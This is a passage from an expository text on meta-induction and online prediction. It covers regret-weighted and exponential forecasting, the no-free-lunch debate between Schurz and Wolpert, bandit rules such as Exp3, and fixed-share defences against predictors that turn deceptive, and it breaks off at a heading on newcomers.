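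The rare lies cause the investor to make only about four extra mistakes per 1,000 days. He can safely ignore them if he stakes the same amount every day, but not if the analyst lies only on days when the investor has staked most of his savings.

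## Weighting predictors by regret

A forecaster that copies one predictor at a time takes on all of that predictor's error, which is how two deceivers could make imitate-the-best wrong in every round. If it averages the forecasts instead, one predictor's error affects it only in proportion to that predictor's weight. A plain average isn't access-optimal, though, because it never gives a good predictor more influence than a bad one. Weights that grow with the forecaster's regret toward each predictor shift towards the better predictors in a way that deceivers can't exploit.

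### Simple and exponential weights

In *simple regret weighting*, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a running total of the regret toward each predictor, starting from zero.
2. Give each predictor a weight equal to that regret if it is positive, and zero otherwise.
3. Announce the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.
4. If every weight is zero, as in the first round, announce a fallback forecast, such as the plain average.
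5. After the event, update the regrets.

In the four-day rain example, the forecaster's regret was 0.6 toward predictor A and −0.6 toward B, so on the fifth day the forecaster would give A all the weight. B would get weight again only once the forecaster's total loss exceeded B's.

*Exponential regret weighting* replaces step 2. The forecaster gives each predictor the weight exp(ηR), where R is its regret toward that predictor and η is the *learning rate*, a positive number that sets how strongly each round's loss changes the weights. The forecaster's own total loss is part of every regret, so it cancels out of the average, and only the differences between the predictors' losses matter. At a learning rate of 0.136, for example, a predictor 5 points ahead of another has about twice its weight, and one 50 points ahead has nearly 900 times its weight. *Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2020) describes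 simple weighting as forgetting a poor predictor immediately and exponential weighting as forgetting it gradually.

Both rules need a *convex* loss function, meaning that the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never greater than the weighted average of their losses. Suppose two predictors give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it rains. Their absolute losses are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, and the averaged forecast of 0.7 also has a loss of 0.3. With squared loss, their losses are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the averaged forecast has a loss of only 0.09. Some questions require a single answer and don't allow averaging, so they need other methods. An investor can do the equivalent of averaging by dividing his stake among his analysts' tips in proportion to the analysts' weights.

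### A bound that holds against any predictor

With m predictors and a convex loss between 0 and 1, the forecaster's regret after n rounds of simple regret weighting is at most √(mn). The proof tracks S, the sum of the squares of the positive regrets, which starts at zero.

1. In each round, the regret toward predictor i changes by dᵢ, the forecaster's loss minus the predictor's loss. This is between −1 and 1.
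2. Let wᵢ be the predictor's weight before the round. The square of its positive regret after the round is then at most (wᵢ + dᵢ)², or wᵢ² + 2wᵢdᵢ + dᵢ². (This also holds if the regret was negative before the round, because wᵢ is then zero and the new regret is less than dᵢ.)
3. Add this up over all the predictors. The middle terms come to twice the total weight, multiplied by the difference between the forecaster's loss and the weighted average of the predictors' losses. The forecaster has announced exactly that weighted average of their forecasts, so by convexity the difference is zero or negative. (If all the weights are zero, so are the middle terms.)
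4. Each dᵢ² is at most 1, so the last terms add at most m.
5. S therefore grows by at most m per round and is at most mn after n rounds.
6. The square of any one positive regret is part of S, so no regret can exceed √(mn).

Dividing by n shows that the gap in success rates is at most √(m/n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Simple regret weighting is therefore access-optimal in every game with a convex loss.

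No step requires an assumption about the events or how the predictors choose their forecasts. The predictors may know the next event, the forecaster's rule and everyone's current weight, and they may conspire. They can choose any dᵢ the loss function allows, but they can't make the sum in step 3 positive, because the forecaster averages the forecasts they have announced. When the forecaster has a large regret toward a predictor, it also gives that predictor a large weight. It therefore shares most of the predictor's next success or failure, so the regret can't keep growing at the maximum rate.

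The bound limits only the forecaster's regret, so if every predictor is wrong in every round, the forecaster is wrong too. It also does not account for what the predictors would have forecast if the forecaster had treated them differently.

### A smaller bound with exponential weights

If the forecaster knows the number of rounds n in advance, it can use exponential weights with a learning rate of η = √(8 ln m / n), where m is the number of predictors. Its regret is then at most √(n ln m / 2). The proof is based on the sum of the weights. The forecaster's own loss cancels out, so a predictor with total loss L can be given the weight exp(−ηL). Each predictor starts with zero loss and therefore a weight of 1, so the sum starts at m.

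1. After n rounds, the sum is at least the weight of the best predictor, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that predictor's total loss.
2. In each round, the sum is multiplied by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the predictors. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this factor is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8), where the average uses the same weights. By convexity, the forecaster's loss is no greater than that average loss, so the factor is at most exp(−η × forecaster's loss + η²/8).
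3. After n rounds, the sum is therefore at most m × exp(−ηF + η²n/8), where F is the forecaster's total loss.
4. Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives F − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

The term (ln m)/η is large if the forecaster learns too slowly, and ηn/8 is large if it overreacts to single rounds. The learning rate above makes the two terms equal. With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, that rate is 0.136 and each term is about 17, so the regret is at most about 34, compared with a bound of 100 for simple weighting.

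| Predictors | Rounds | Bound on regret, simple weights | Bound on regret, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 27 | 12 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 87 | 37 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59 |

The simple bound in the last row is uninformative, because nobody can lose more than 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds. The exponential bound grows only with the logarithm of the pool size, so a forecaster can consult many predictors without raising it much. For an investor with three analysts, the exponential bound is 0.047 per day after one year and 0.015 per day after ten.

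If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the forecaster can lower the learning rate over time, using √(8 ln m / n) in round n. Schurz bounds the regret in this case by 1.77 √(n ln m), which is about 85 for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds. If the learning rate η is constant, the term ηn/8 in the regret bound grows in proportion to n, which a malicious predictor can exploit.

Squared loss allows a much stronger guarantee. Sterkenburg points out that for an important class of convex losses, which includes squared loss, total regret stays below a constant that depends only on the size of the pool. With a learning rate of ½, the η²/8 term in step 2 disappears, and regret never exceeds 2 ln m, however long the game lasts. For ten predictors, that is about 4.6 points.

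### The two deceivers again

Suppose the forecaster now uses simple regret weighting with absolute loss against the systematic deceivers A and B. Whichever deceiver has more weight is always wrong, and the other is right. When they are tied, A is wrong and B is right. The forecaster's first forecast is ½.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Who is wrong | Forecaster's loss | Regret toward A afterwards | Regret toward B afterwards |
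|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | B | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

After six rounds, the forecaster has lost 4.25 points and each deceiver has lost 3. The forecaster's regret is therefore 1.25, within the bound of √12, or about 3.46. Imitate-the-best lost all six points against the same two deceivers.

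In rounds 2 and 4, B has all the weight, so the forecaster loses a full point, as if it had copied a favourite. But as both regrets grow, each round shifts the shares less, and the forecast moves towards an even average. After 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's regret is about 16 and its success rate is 0.48, compared with 0.50 for each deceiver. Imitate-the-best would still have a success rate of zero.

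The guarantee is more useful when the pool contains an honest predictor. If the pool includes the weather service that is right on 70% of days, the service loses 300 points over 1,000 days, so the forecaster loses at most 355 with simple weights and 323 with exponential ones, whatever A and B do. The avoidance rule made about 353 mistakes in the same pool, but regret weighting needs no test and has no threshold for a predictor to stay just below. The ten predictors that kept their drop at 0.19 held the avoidance rule to 53% accuracy in the long run. Under regret weighting, the forecaster's average loss would fall to 0.3 or less, because the weather service's average loss is 0.3.

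The forecaster can even benefit from deceivers. In the pool of ten clairvoyant deceivers and the weather service, at least one deceiver has an average loss of 0.1 or less, so the forecaster's average loss must also fall to that level, compared with 0.3 under the avoidance rule.

### Why success rates make poor weights

Weighting each predictor by its success rate, which psychologists call Franklin's rule, fails even if every predictor is honest. Suppose it rains every day, A always forecasts 1 and B always forecasts 0.5. Their success rates are 1 and 0.5, so A gets two thirds of the weight and the forecaster announces 0.83. It loses 0.17 a day forever, although A has never been wrong. Under simple regret weighting, the forecaster would start with the plain average, 0.75, and lose 0.25. B would have lost 0.5, so its weight would be zero. From the second day the forecaster would copy A, and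 its regret would stay at 0.25.

Schurz explains that success weighting keeps giving weight to predictors that do worse than the forecaster, and in a large pool they can together outweigh a good one. Suppose one predictor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and twenty others guess at random. The good predictor gets only 8% of the weight, and the forecaster's success rate ends up near 53%.

Surprisingly, success weighting beats simple regret weighting against the two deceivers, with a regret of 0.77 after six rounds compared with 1.25. The deceivers' success rates stay close together, so the success-weighted forecaster nearly averages their predictions from early on. A plain average would have had no regret. Neither success weighting nor simple regret weighting is access-optimal.

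### The no-free-lunch objection

Regret weighting never does much worse than any predictor in its pool, and it does far better than some of them in some games. In 1996, however, David Wolpert published *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to rule out such advantages. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz 2016) calls the result a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism about induction.

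For yes-or-no events and absolute loss, the relevant version is easy to prove. If every possible sequence of events counts equally, then after any given past, half of the sequences continue with a 1 and half with a 0. A forecast of p loses 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, which averages ½ whatever p is. So every method without access to future outcomes loses half a point per round on average, whether it uses careful induction, guesses, or predicts the opposite of what induction recommends.

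A three-day weather example shows how this is consistent with the regret bound. The pool contains one predictor that always forecasts rain and one that always forecasts a dry day. The table compares simple regret weighting with a forecaster that always gives rain a probability of ½.

| Sequences of three days | How many | Loss with regret weighting | Loss when always saying ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weather on all three days | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
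| Weather changes on the last day only | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weather changes on the second day | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average over all eight | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Regret weighting gains one point on each of the two most regular sequences and loses half a point on each of the four where the weather changes on the second day. The averages are equal, as they have to be.

As sequences get longer, a smaller share of them are regular. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, points out that for infinite sequences, equal weighting gives zero probability to all the worlds in which regret weighting has a lasting advantage over an inferior method. There are still uncountably many such worlds, and they are the only ones where intelligent prediction can succeed. Schurz argues that nobody should exclude them in advance, and so nobody should restrict themselves to a *prior*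 (a probability distribution chosen before seeing evidence) that treats all sequences as equally likely.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he never assumed that all possible worlds are equally likely. He counts them equally as a mathematical tool, and he gets the same result by averaging over all possible priors. If one method beats another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the others. A defender of induction would therefore have to say how the real distribution over worlds differs from a uniform one, not just that it does.

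Schurz answers that a uniform average over priors is just a uniform prior at one remove. He is right about Wolpert's average, which by symmetry gives every sequence the same probability. But his illustration doesn't support the point. He averages uniformly over the possible biases of a coin and gets a probability of ½ for heads, which is correct only for the first toss. After nine heads in ten tosses, the same average gives a probability of 10/12 for another head. This is the induction-friendly prior associated with Laplace, under which learning from experience works well. (Wolpert accuses Schurz of advocating that very prior and objects that statistical physics contradicts it. Schurz says he has never favoured it, since meta-induction isn't tied to any prior.)

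Wolpert's most concrete example concerns cross-validation, a standard machine learning technique that tests several learning methods on held-back data and then uses the one with the fewest errors. He compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which uses the one with the most errors, and proves that under some prior, anti-cross-validation does better than a coin toss while cross-validation does worse. He concludes that in this sense, nobody can guarantee that a method like cross-validation will succeed whenever any method does. Schurz accepts the example but says that it doesn't refute access-optimality, because anti-cross-validation is not among the methods that cross-validation chooses from. Once a forecaster using regret weighting can consult anti-cross-validation, the forecaster's success rate will catch up with that technique's wherever it is the best.

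Wolpert doesn't dispute the regret bounds either. In his terms, they are "head-to-head" results, which compare two methods on the same sequence, whereas his theorems average each method's performance separately. He holds that a head-to-head advantage gives no reason to prefer one method to another under the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory.

This seems too strong. The regret bound holds on every sequence, so under any prior, the forecaster's expected loss is at most √(mn) more than that of any predictor in the pool. Someone who is sure of their prior can work out the best forecast from it directly and has little use for the bound, but it protects someone who is unsure against choosing the wrong predictor. If all sequences are equally likely, this protection doesn't increase their expected loss for yes-or-no events with absolute loss.

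Wolpert's theorem shows that, without assumptions, there is no reason to expect any method to do better than guessing. The regret bound is consistent with this because it doesn't guarantee that the pool contains a good predictor. Whether Schurz has answered Hume depends on whether a justification of induction has to guarantee success or only show that no accessible alternative does better. Wolpert's theorem covers only methods without foresight, so it doesn't apply to games with clairvoyant deceivers.

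Wolpert also considers the regret guarantees weak for actual science, because scientists rarely revise their theories after each new observation and seldom compare more than a few at a time. This objection applies less to someone who consults several weather services and can score them every day.

### How the rules did in simulations

Schurz argues that in short games, regret weighting does well on regular sequences, as induction does, and avoids heavy losses on irregular ones, as a cautious forecaster does. He and Thorn tested this on all 1,048,576 yes-or-no sequences of 20 rounds. Of the three predictors in their pool, one predicted whichever event had been more frequent so far, one predicted the less frequent event, and one always predicted ½. Imitate-the-best and both kinds of regret weighting had access to all three.

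With absolute loss, all six methods averaged exactly 10 points out of 20, as Wolpert's theorem requires. But imitate-the-best fell well below 10 on some sequences, while the regret-weighting rules stayed near or above 10 because they could fall back on the predictor that always predicted ½. Simple weighting scored higher on very regular sequences because it dropped that predictor sooner, while exponential weighting was better at avoiding losses on irregular ones.

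Schurz and Thorn also tested predictors on every 20-round sequence of events with values of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. With squared loss, a predictor that always predicted 0.5 had the highest average score, 17.87 out of 20. Exponential weighting followed with 17.78, then simple weighting with 17.55 and imitate-the-best with 17.50. A predictor that forecast the average of past events scored 17.49. Most of these sequences are irregular, which favours cautious predictions. Exponential weighting came within 0.09 points of the most cautious predictor without advance information that caution would score well.

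Schurz and Thorn then tested the methods on real data. One test used 20 sets of comparisons, such as which of two German cities is larger. The predictors were simple cues, such as whether a city has a university or a first-division football club. Each set was run for 100 games of 100 comparisons. With squared loss, exponential weighting beat simple weighting and imitate-the-best in all 20 sets, and it beat the best single cue in 15 of them. A weighted average can beat every predictor in the pool under squared loss, because when forecasts conflict, the loss of their average is smaller than the average of their losses. With absolute loss, imitate-the-best usually beat simple weighting, and simple weighting usually beat exponential weighting.

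In another test, the predictors were people in a football-tipping competition at Monash University in Australia, who gave the probability that the first-named team would win. The data covered 1,514 matches from 2005 to 2012. Of the 1,072 participants, Schurz and Thorn used the 31 who had tipped at least three quarters of the matches. The results with absolute loss were:

| Method | Average score per match | Points behind the best tipster |
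|---|---|---|
| Best human tipster | 0.6171 | – |
| Imitate-the-best | 0.6125 | 7 |
| Simple regret weighting | 0.6101 | 11 |
| Exponential regret weighting | 0.6058 | 17 |

Both rules did far better than their worst-case bounds for this pool, which are 217 points for simple weighting and 128 for exponential weighting with a falling learning rate. With squared loss, the order of the three rules was reversed, and exponential weighting came closest to the best tipster.

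Imitate-the-best did well here even though the lead changed often. But Schurz and Thorn applied the rules to tips people had already made, so no tipster could react to being followed.

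## When the forecaster must pick a single answer

Regret weighting averages the predictors' forecasts, but some decisions don't allow an average. A customs officer, for example, must either search a lorry or let it through. When the weighted average of the forecasts is 0.6, the forecaster still has to answer 0 or 1. If it rounds up to 1 and the outcome is 0, it loses a full point, whereas the unrounded forecast would have lost 0.6. The proof of the regret bound also fails, because it relies on the forecaster's loss being no greater than the weighted average of the predictors' losses, and a rounded answer can lose up to twice that.

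### An event that always contradicts the forecaster

Rounding differently doesn't help, because no *deterministic* rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same record and forecasts, is access-optimal when answers must be yes or no. The proof, which Feldbacher-Escamilla traces to Thomas Cover's work in 1965, uses the same game in which the one-favourite rules failed. One predictor always answers 1, another always answers 0, and the event is always the opposite of the forecaster's answer. After n rounds the forecaster has been wrong n times and at least one of the two predictors has been right at least n/2 times, so the forecaster's regret is at least n/2.

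The proof also covers majority votes, weighted votes and rules that ignore the predictors. It still holds if the forecaster can choose from more than two answers, because the event can be 0 whenever the forecaster answers 1, and 1 whenever it answers anything else.

The two predictors are too simple to deceive anybody. The events don't require foresight, because anyone who knows the forecaster's rule and the record can work out the forecaster's next answer. For example, smugglers who know how a customs officer chooses lorries can load contraband only onto those he won't search.

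Feldbacher-Escamilla proposes to exclude such games by requiring predictors to be consistent. Each would give a probability as well as an answer, and would answer 1 only if it gave 1 a probability above ½. In the long run, the probability it gave to its own answer would also have to match its success rate. If the two constant predictors are each right half the time, both must give every event a probability of ½ and therefore the same answer, but their answers differ. However, a forecaster can't make a deceptive predictor follow these rules. Feldbacher-Escamilla also concedes that nobody could apply the second rule during a game, since it refers to a success rate in the limit.

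### What a majority vote can still guarantee

If one predictor is never wrong, a deterministic forecaster can limit its errors by answering with the majority of the predictors that haven't yet made a mistake. Each of its errors eliminates at least half of those remaining, so with m predictors it makes at most log₂ m errors. For a pool of 1,000, the maximum is 9, compared with 999 for a forecaster that copies the first predictor that hasn't yet made a mistake.

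The *weighted majority* rule, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, extends this to pools without a perfect predictor. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the forecaster multiplies the weight by a fixed factor β, between 0 and 1, each time the predictor is wrong. The forecaster gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. If the best predictor makes L mistakes, the forecaster makes at most

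(ln m + L ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best of three predictors is wrong 20 times in 1,000 rounds, a good choice of β limits the forecaster to 50 mistakes. If the best predictor is wrong 300 times, even the best β allows up to 637 mistakes, which is worse than guessing. The bound stays above twice the best predictor's number of mistakes, however close β is to 1.

*Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* claims that a suitable β reduces the regret to the order of √(n ln m). That can't be right in general, because Cover's proof applies to this rule too. The two systematic deceivers are also a counterexample. In each round, whichever deceiver has more weight outvotes the other and is wrong, so the forecaster is wrong in every round while each deceiver is wrong in only about half of them.

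### Drawing the answer at random

The forecaster can avoid being predictable by using the weights as probabilities. Once all the predictors have answered, it answers 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by predictors that answered 1. This is equivalent to picking a predictor at random in proportion to the weights and copying its answer.

If 60% of the weight is behind 1 and the event is 0, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.6, which equals the weighted average of the predictors' losses. The step that failed for rounded answers therefore works, and the regret bounds for averaging hold for expected regret. (With simple weights, the forecaster should update its regrets using its expected loss, so that a lucky or unlucky draw doesn't affect them.) Schurz notes that the result holds for any loss function, convex or not.

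Luck affects the success rate less as the number of rounds grows. A version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance that the actual loss after 1,000 rounds is no more than 39 points above the expected loss, or 0.039 per round. After 100,000 rounds, the margin is 0.004 per round. This counts against Feldbacher-Escamilla's objection that a guarantee for expected success becomes less informative over time because the number of possible sequences keeps growing.

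A more serious limitation is that neither the event nor the predictors may react to the draw in the same round. They may know the rule, the current weights and every earlier draw. Feldbacher-Escamilla states the condition for the event. If r is the weighted average of the forecasts, then

P(answer is 1 | event is 1, average is r) = P(answer is 1 | average is r).

This isn't enough if the predictors can foresee the draw. Suppose every event is 1, and two deceivers know which of them the forecaster will copy. The one that will be copied answers 0, and the other answers 1. The forecaster always answers 0, so its answer doesn't depend on the event, but it is always wrong.

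The two systematic deceivers show why this condition matters. If they see only the weights, the one with more weight is wrong in each round. The forecaster's expected losses then equal those of a forecaster that averages, so its expected success rate comes close to the deceivers' in the long run. If they see the draw, whichever one the forecaster copies is wrong, so the forecaster is wrong every time, while each deceiver is right about half the time.

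Drawing at random only after the predictors have answered hides the result from ordinary predictors, but not from clairvoyants or anyone who can work out what a poor random number generator will produce. As one way to implement the rule, Feldbacher-Escamilla suggests a fixed pattern that alternates between 1 and 0 whenever the average is ½, but he warns that this fails against an adversary who knows the scheme.

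The event may also react to the answer itself. A customs officer can safely roll a die when a lorry arrives, because the smugglers have already loaded it. But if a traffic service picks one of two routes at random and announces it as the faster, drivers will hear the announcement and fill the road. Schurz considers the need to rule out such reactions a strong disadvantage for his own purpose, because an answer to Hume can't assume that the world doesn't react.

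### A group that divides its answers

Schurz's alternative, first proposed in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, doesn't rely on chance. A group of k forecasters shares one set of weights and calculates the weighted average r. Then rk members, rounded to the nearest whole number, answer 1 and the rest answer 0. If there are ten members and r is 0.62, six answer 1 and four answer 0. If the event is 0, their average loss is 0.60, compared with 0.62 for a single forecaster who could announce the average. Even if the event reacts to all ten answers, the group's average loss stays close to that of averaging.

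Rounding changes rk by at most ½, so it changes the share of members giving each answer, and hence the average loss, by at most 1/(2k). Thorn and Schurz give the same figure for the extra loss. Schurz's 2020 slides have a more general term for q possible answers, which must be read as (q − 1)/(2k), not (q − 1)/k². For example, if three members face an average of ½, two of them have to give the same answer. If those two are wrong, the group loses ⅔ on average, which is ⅙ more than ½. With q = 2 and k = 3, (q − 1)/(2k) is exactly ⅙, while (q − 1)/k² is only ⅑.

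With simple weights, the group's average regret per round is therefore at most √(m/n) + 1/(2k). The 1/(2k) term is 0.01 for a group of 50 and ½ for a single member, which is the same shortfall as in Cover's proof.

### Does the group's average help its members?

Suppose the three members use the two constant predictors, the weights are nearly even, and each event contradicts the majority of the group. The members have a fixed order, with the first member the first to answer 1 and the third the last. The first member then always answers 1 and the third always answers 0, so each of these two is right half the time. The second is always in the majority, so it is never right. The group's success rate is ⅓, which is within the guarantee, but the guarantee does not hold for each member separately.

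Taking turns in the middle position would spread the losses in this game, but events could still contradict one particular member in every round, whatever her position. She follows a deterministic rule, so Cover's proof applies to her even though she belongs to a group.

Thorn and Schurz therefore assume that the members share their success. Everyone then receives the group's average, and Schurz concludes that cooperation can overcome the impossibility result for each individual. This is convincing when the members can share what they gain from being right. Ten farmers who must each decide whether to harvest before possible rain could divide their answers in this way and pool the proceeds. The guarantee gives each farmer a reason to join the pool, but it doesn't give her a reason to believe the answer the group assigns to her. Someone who just wants to know whether it will rain gains nothing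 when other members are right. Nor can anyone combine the group's answers into a single answer with the same guarantee, because the event could contradict that answer too.

The farmers would also need a way to enforce the agreement. Suppose the average forecast for rain is 0.9 and it rains on 90% of such days. The farmer the group tells to bet on a dry day will usually be wrong, so she would do better on her own by betting on rain and keeping the proceeds, even if all the predictors are honest.

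The group could combine the two remedies by drawing lots in each round to decide who gives which answer. If nobody can foresee the lots, each member's expected loss equals the group's average loss, even without sharing. Members who share are protected even if somebody can foresee the lots.

### When only the followed predictor's result is visible

Every rule so far requires the forecaster to score all the predictors after each round, which often isn't possible. For example, a patient finds out how the chosen treatment went but not how the others would have gone. Computer scientists call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

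Imitate-the-best can then fail even when the predictors are honest. Suppose one is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and the forecaster tries each once. There is an 18% chance that the better one is wrong and the other is right. The better predictor then has an observed success rate of zero. The other's rate will always stay above zero, so the forecaster never tries the better one again.

To avoid this, the forecaster has to keep trying predictors that look worse. Exp3, a rule from Auer and colleagues (2002), draws a predictor at random, mostly according to exponential weights but with a small minimum probability for each. If the predictor is right, the rule divides its score by the probability of drawing it. A predictor that the forecaster follows one time in ten thus gets ten points for a right answer, which on average makes up for the nine rounds in which the forecaster couldn't see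 its result.

The expected regret of Exp3 is at most 2√((e − 1)mn ln m), where e is about 2.718. The table compares this with the bound for exponential weights when the forecaster sees every result.

| Predictors | Rounds | Bound on regret, all results visible | Bound on regret, only the followed predictor's visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 12 | 75 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 37 | 238 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 34 | 398 |

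A forecaster with three predictors needs 220 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.05 if it sees every predictor's result, and about 9,060 if it sees only one result per round. For an investor who chooses once per trading day, that is less than a year in the first case and 36 years in the second. In the second case, better algorithms remove the factor ln m from the square root in the regret bound, but no algorithm can guarantee total regret of lower order than √(mn) with m predictors and n rounds.

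If each predictor is honest and has a constant accuracy, the forecaster can do better over long periods with a rule called UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each predictor's observed success rate, larger for predictors it has seldom tried, and follows the predictor with the highest total. With two predictors whose accuracies are 0.7 and 0.6, its expected shortfall against always following the better one is at most about 1,100 points after a million rounds, compared with a bound of about 3,100 for Exp3. But UCB is deterministic, so deceivers can work out whom it will follow.

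The bound for Exp3 assumes that a predictor's results don't depend on whom the forecaster follows, so it doesn't cover systematic deceivers. Deceivers that can see the draw do less harm here than when all results are visible, because they attract a forecaster by being right when it isn't following them, and this forecaster never sees those rounds. Suppose the pool contains A, B and the weather service that is right on 70% of days. A and B are wrong every time the forecaster tries them, so it soon follows the weather service on nearly all days. As under the avoidance rule, its regret toward A keeps growing, but following A would not have helped. Deceivers that see only the weights are more dangerous, because they can build a good record by being right on the occasional days when the forecaster tries them at low weight.

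The investor could apply the same idea by ignoring his analysts' published records and counting only the tips he bought, which were right less often.

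## Predictors that turn late, join late or return under new names

A long good record takes a long time to undo, and a predictor can exploit this by giving honest advice until the forecaster trusts it and then lying. Suppose newsletter A loses 0.1 points a day for 500 trading days, or two years, while its rival B loses 0.3 points a day. The analyst who writes A then sells it to a share promoter, who keeps the name and recommends worthless shares. From that day A loses one point a day, while B still loses 0.3.

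At the time of the sale, A has lost 50 points in total and B has lost 150. A's lead of 100 points then shrinks by 0.7 a day, so B catches up after about 143 days. An investor who uses imitate-the-best follows A throughout and loses 143 points in that time, while B loses 43. By day 643, the investor and A have each lost 193 points and B has lost 192.9, so the investor's regret is 0.1. The guarantee holds almost perfectly even though he followed a fraud for seven months.

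His regret is low because the 100 points he saved by following A's honest advice offset his later losses. His result would have been the same if he had followed B from the start. If he raised his stakes as his trust grew, however, the later losses may have outweighed the savings. He could have done much better by following A for 500 days and B afterwards, losing only 93 points, but regret toward a single predictor does not measure performance against such a switch. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* notes that this kind of regret can become practically meaningless in changing conditions, for instance if no single predictor does well overall.

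Exponential weighting reacts hardly any faster. At a learning rate of 0.2, A's weight at the time of the sale is about 485 million times B's, and B again needs 143 days to catch up. Testing whether A is less accurate on days when the investor follows it doesn't help either, because there are no days when the investor didn't follow it to compare them with.

### Forgetting old results

The simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, in which the forecaster counts only the most recent rounds. With a window of 100 days, the investor would abandon A after 23 days, when A has lost 30.7 points within the window and B has lost 30.

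A window makes the forecaster less accurate when nobody is lying. Suppose two honest weather services are right on 70% and 60% of days. A forecaster who keeps the whole record will eventually follow the better one almost all the time. With a window of 100 days, the worse service has the better recent record about 7% of the time, no matter how long the forecaster continues. With a window of 20 days, this happens about a quarter of the time. A window also gives a fraud a clean record once it has behaved well for the length of the window.

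The *fixed-share* rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, discounts past performance more gradually. The forecaster uses exponential weights, scaled to add up to 1. After each round, the forecaster also takes a small fraction α of each predictor's weight and divides it equally among the others. With m predictors, each then has a weight of at least α/(m − 1), however bad its record.

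With two predictors and α = 0.01, B always has at least 1% of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.2, each day of fraud multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e^(0.2 × 0.7), or about 1.15. Even if B started from 1%, it would overtake A within about 33 days (ln(99)/0.14). Here B needs only about ten days, because A's advantage over B was small enough for the daily transfers to keep B's weight near 20%.

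The table shows each rule's loss before and after the sale. Loss is measured as absolute error, and A and B are assumed to always err in the same direction, so the loss of an averaged forecast is the average of their losses. The last three rules use a learning rate of 0.2.

| Rule | Loss above A's in the 500 honest days | Loss above B's in the next 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 0 | 100 |
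| Exponential weights | 3.5 | 97 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.001 | 6 | 18 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 21 | 14 |

The smaller share does better overall. Cutting α to a tenth greatly reduces the weight the forecaster wastes on B while A is honest, and it slows recovery only a little because B's weight grows exponentially once A starts lying.

If A had stayed honest forever, the forecaster would have kept losing about 0.04 points a day with α = 0.01, or 0.005 with α = 0.001. Fixed share with a constant α is therefore not access-optimal.

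### Guarantees against sequences of predictors

Fixed share has a regret bound of its own, in which the benchmark is a sequence of predictors, such as A for 500 rounds and then B. One could treat every such sequence as a separate predictor and apply exponential weights to all of them. With ten predictors, 1,000 rounds and five switches, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ sequences, far too many to track. But fixed share produces exactly the same forecasts as exponential weighting over all possible sequences, provided that sequences with more switches start with less weight. The bound for exponential weights then carries over. For a convex loss between 0 and 1, the forecaster's regret after n rounds toward any sequence with k switches is at most

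(1/η) × [ln m + k ln((m − 1)/α) + (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηn/8.

The first term in the square brackets accounts for finding the first predictor in the sequence, the second for the k switches, and the third for being ready to switch in the rounds where the sequence doesn't. With ten predictors, 1,000 rounds and the best choices of α and η, the bound is 34 for no switches, 79 for one, 150 for five and 269 for twenty. The bound for twenty switches is more than a quarter of a point per round, so the guarantee is useful only if the best sequence switches rarely.

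Computer scientists also use *adaptive regret*, the forecaster's largest regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. Under exponential weighting, the forecaster's regret toward B was 97 points over the 143 days after the sale, although its regret over the whole game was small. Fixed share limits regret over every stretch because it keeps every predictor's weight from becoming negligible. With α = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.2, regret over any 143 consecutive days is at most 34 points.

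These bounds require the forecaster to choose α well, which depends on how many switches to expect. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) avoids this by setting α to 1/t in round t. For squared loss and similar losses, each switch then adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of time. The paper also gives a version for sequences that keep returning to a few good predictors, such as one weather service in summer and another in winter. There, the term added for returning to an earlier predictor doesn't depend on how many others are in the pool.

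Tracking changes is harder if the forecaster sees only the results of the predictor it follows. In this setting, a variant of Exp3 has regret of order √(kmn ln(mn)) against any sequence of predictors with up to k switches, but the forecaster needs to know k to tune it.

Schurz applies fixed share to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the 1940s. Every emerald seen so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well a rule that predicts green until some future date and blue afterwards. A pool that included every such rule would fill up with absurd ones. With fixed share, the forecaster can keep only the basic methods in its pool and still be access-optimal with respect to all combinations of them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the share α falls over time. Newsletter A is a practical case of Goodman's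 puzzle. Until the day of the sale, its record was the same as that of a newsletter that would stay honest, so no rule based on the record could have predicted the change.

### Newcomers

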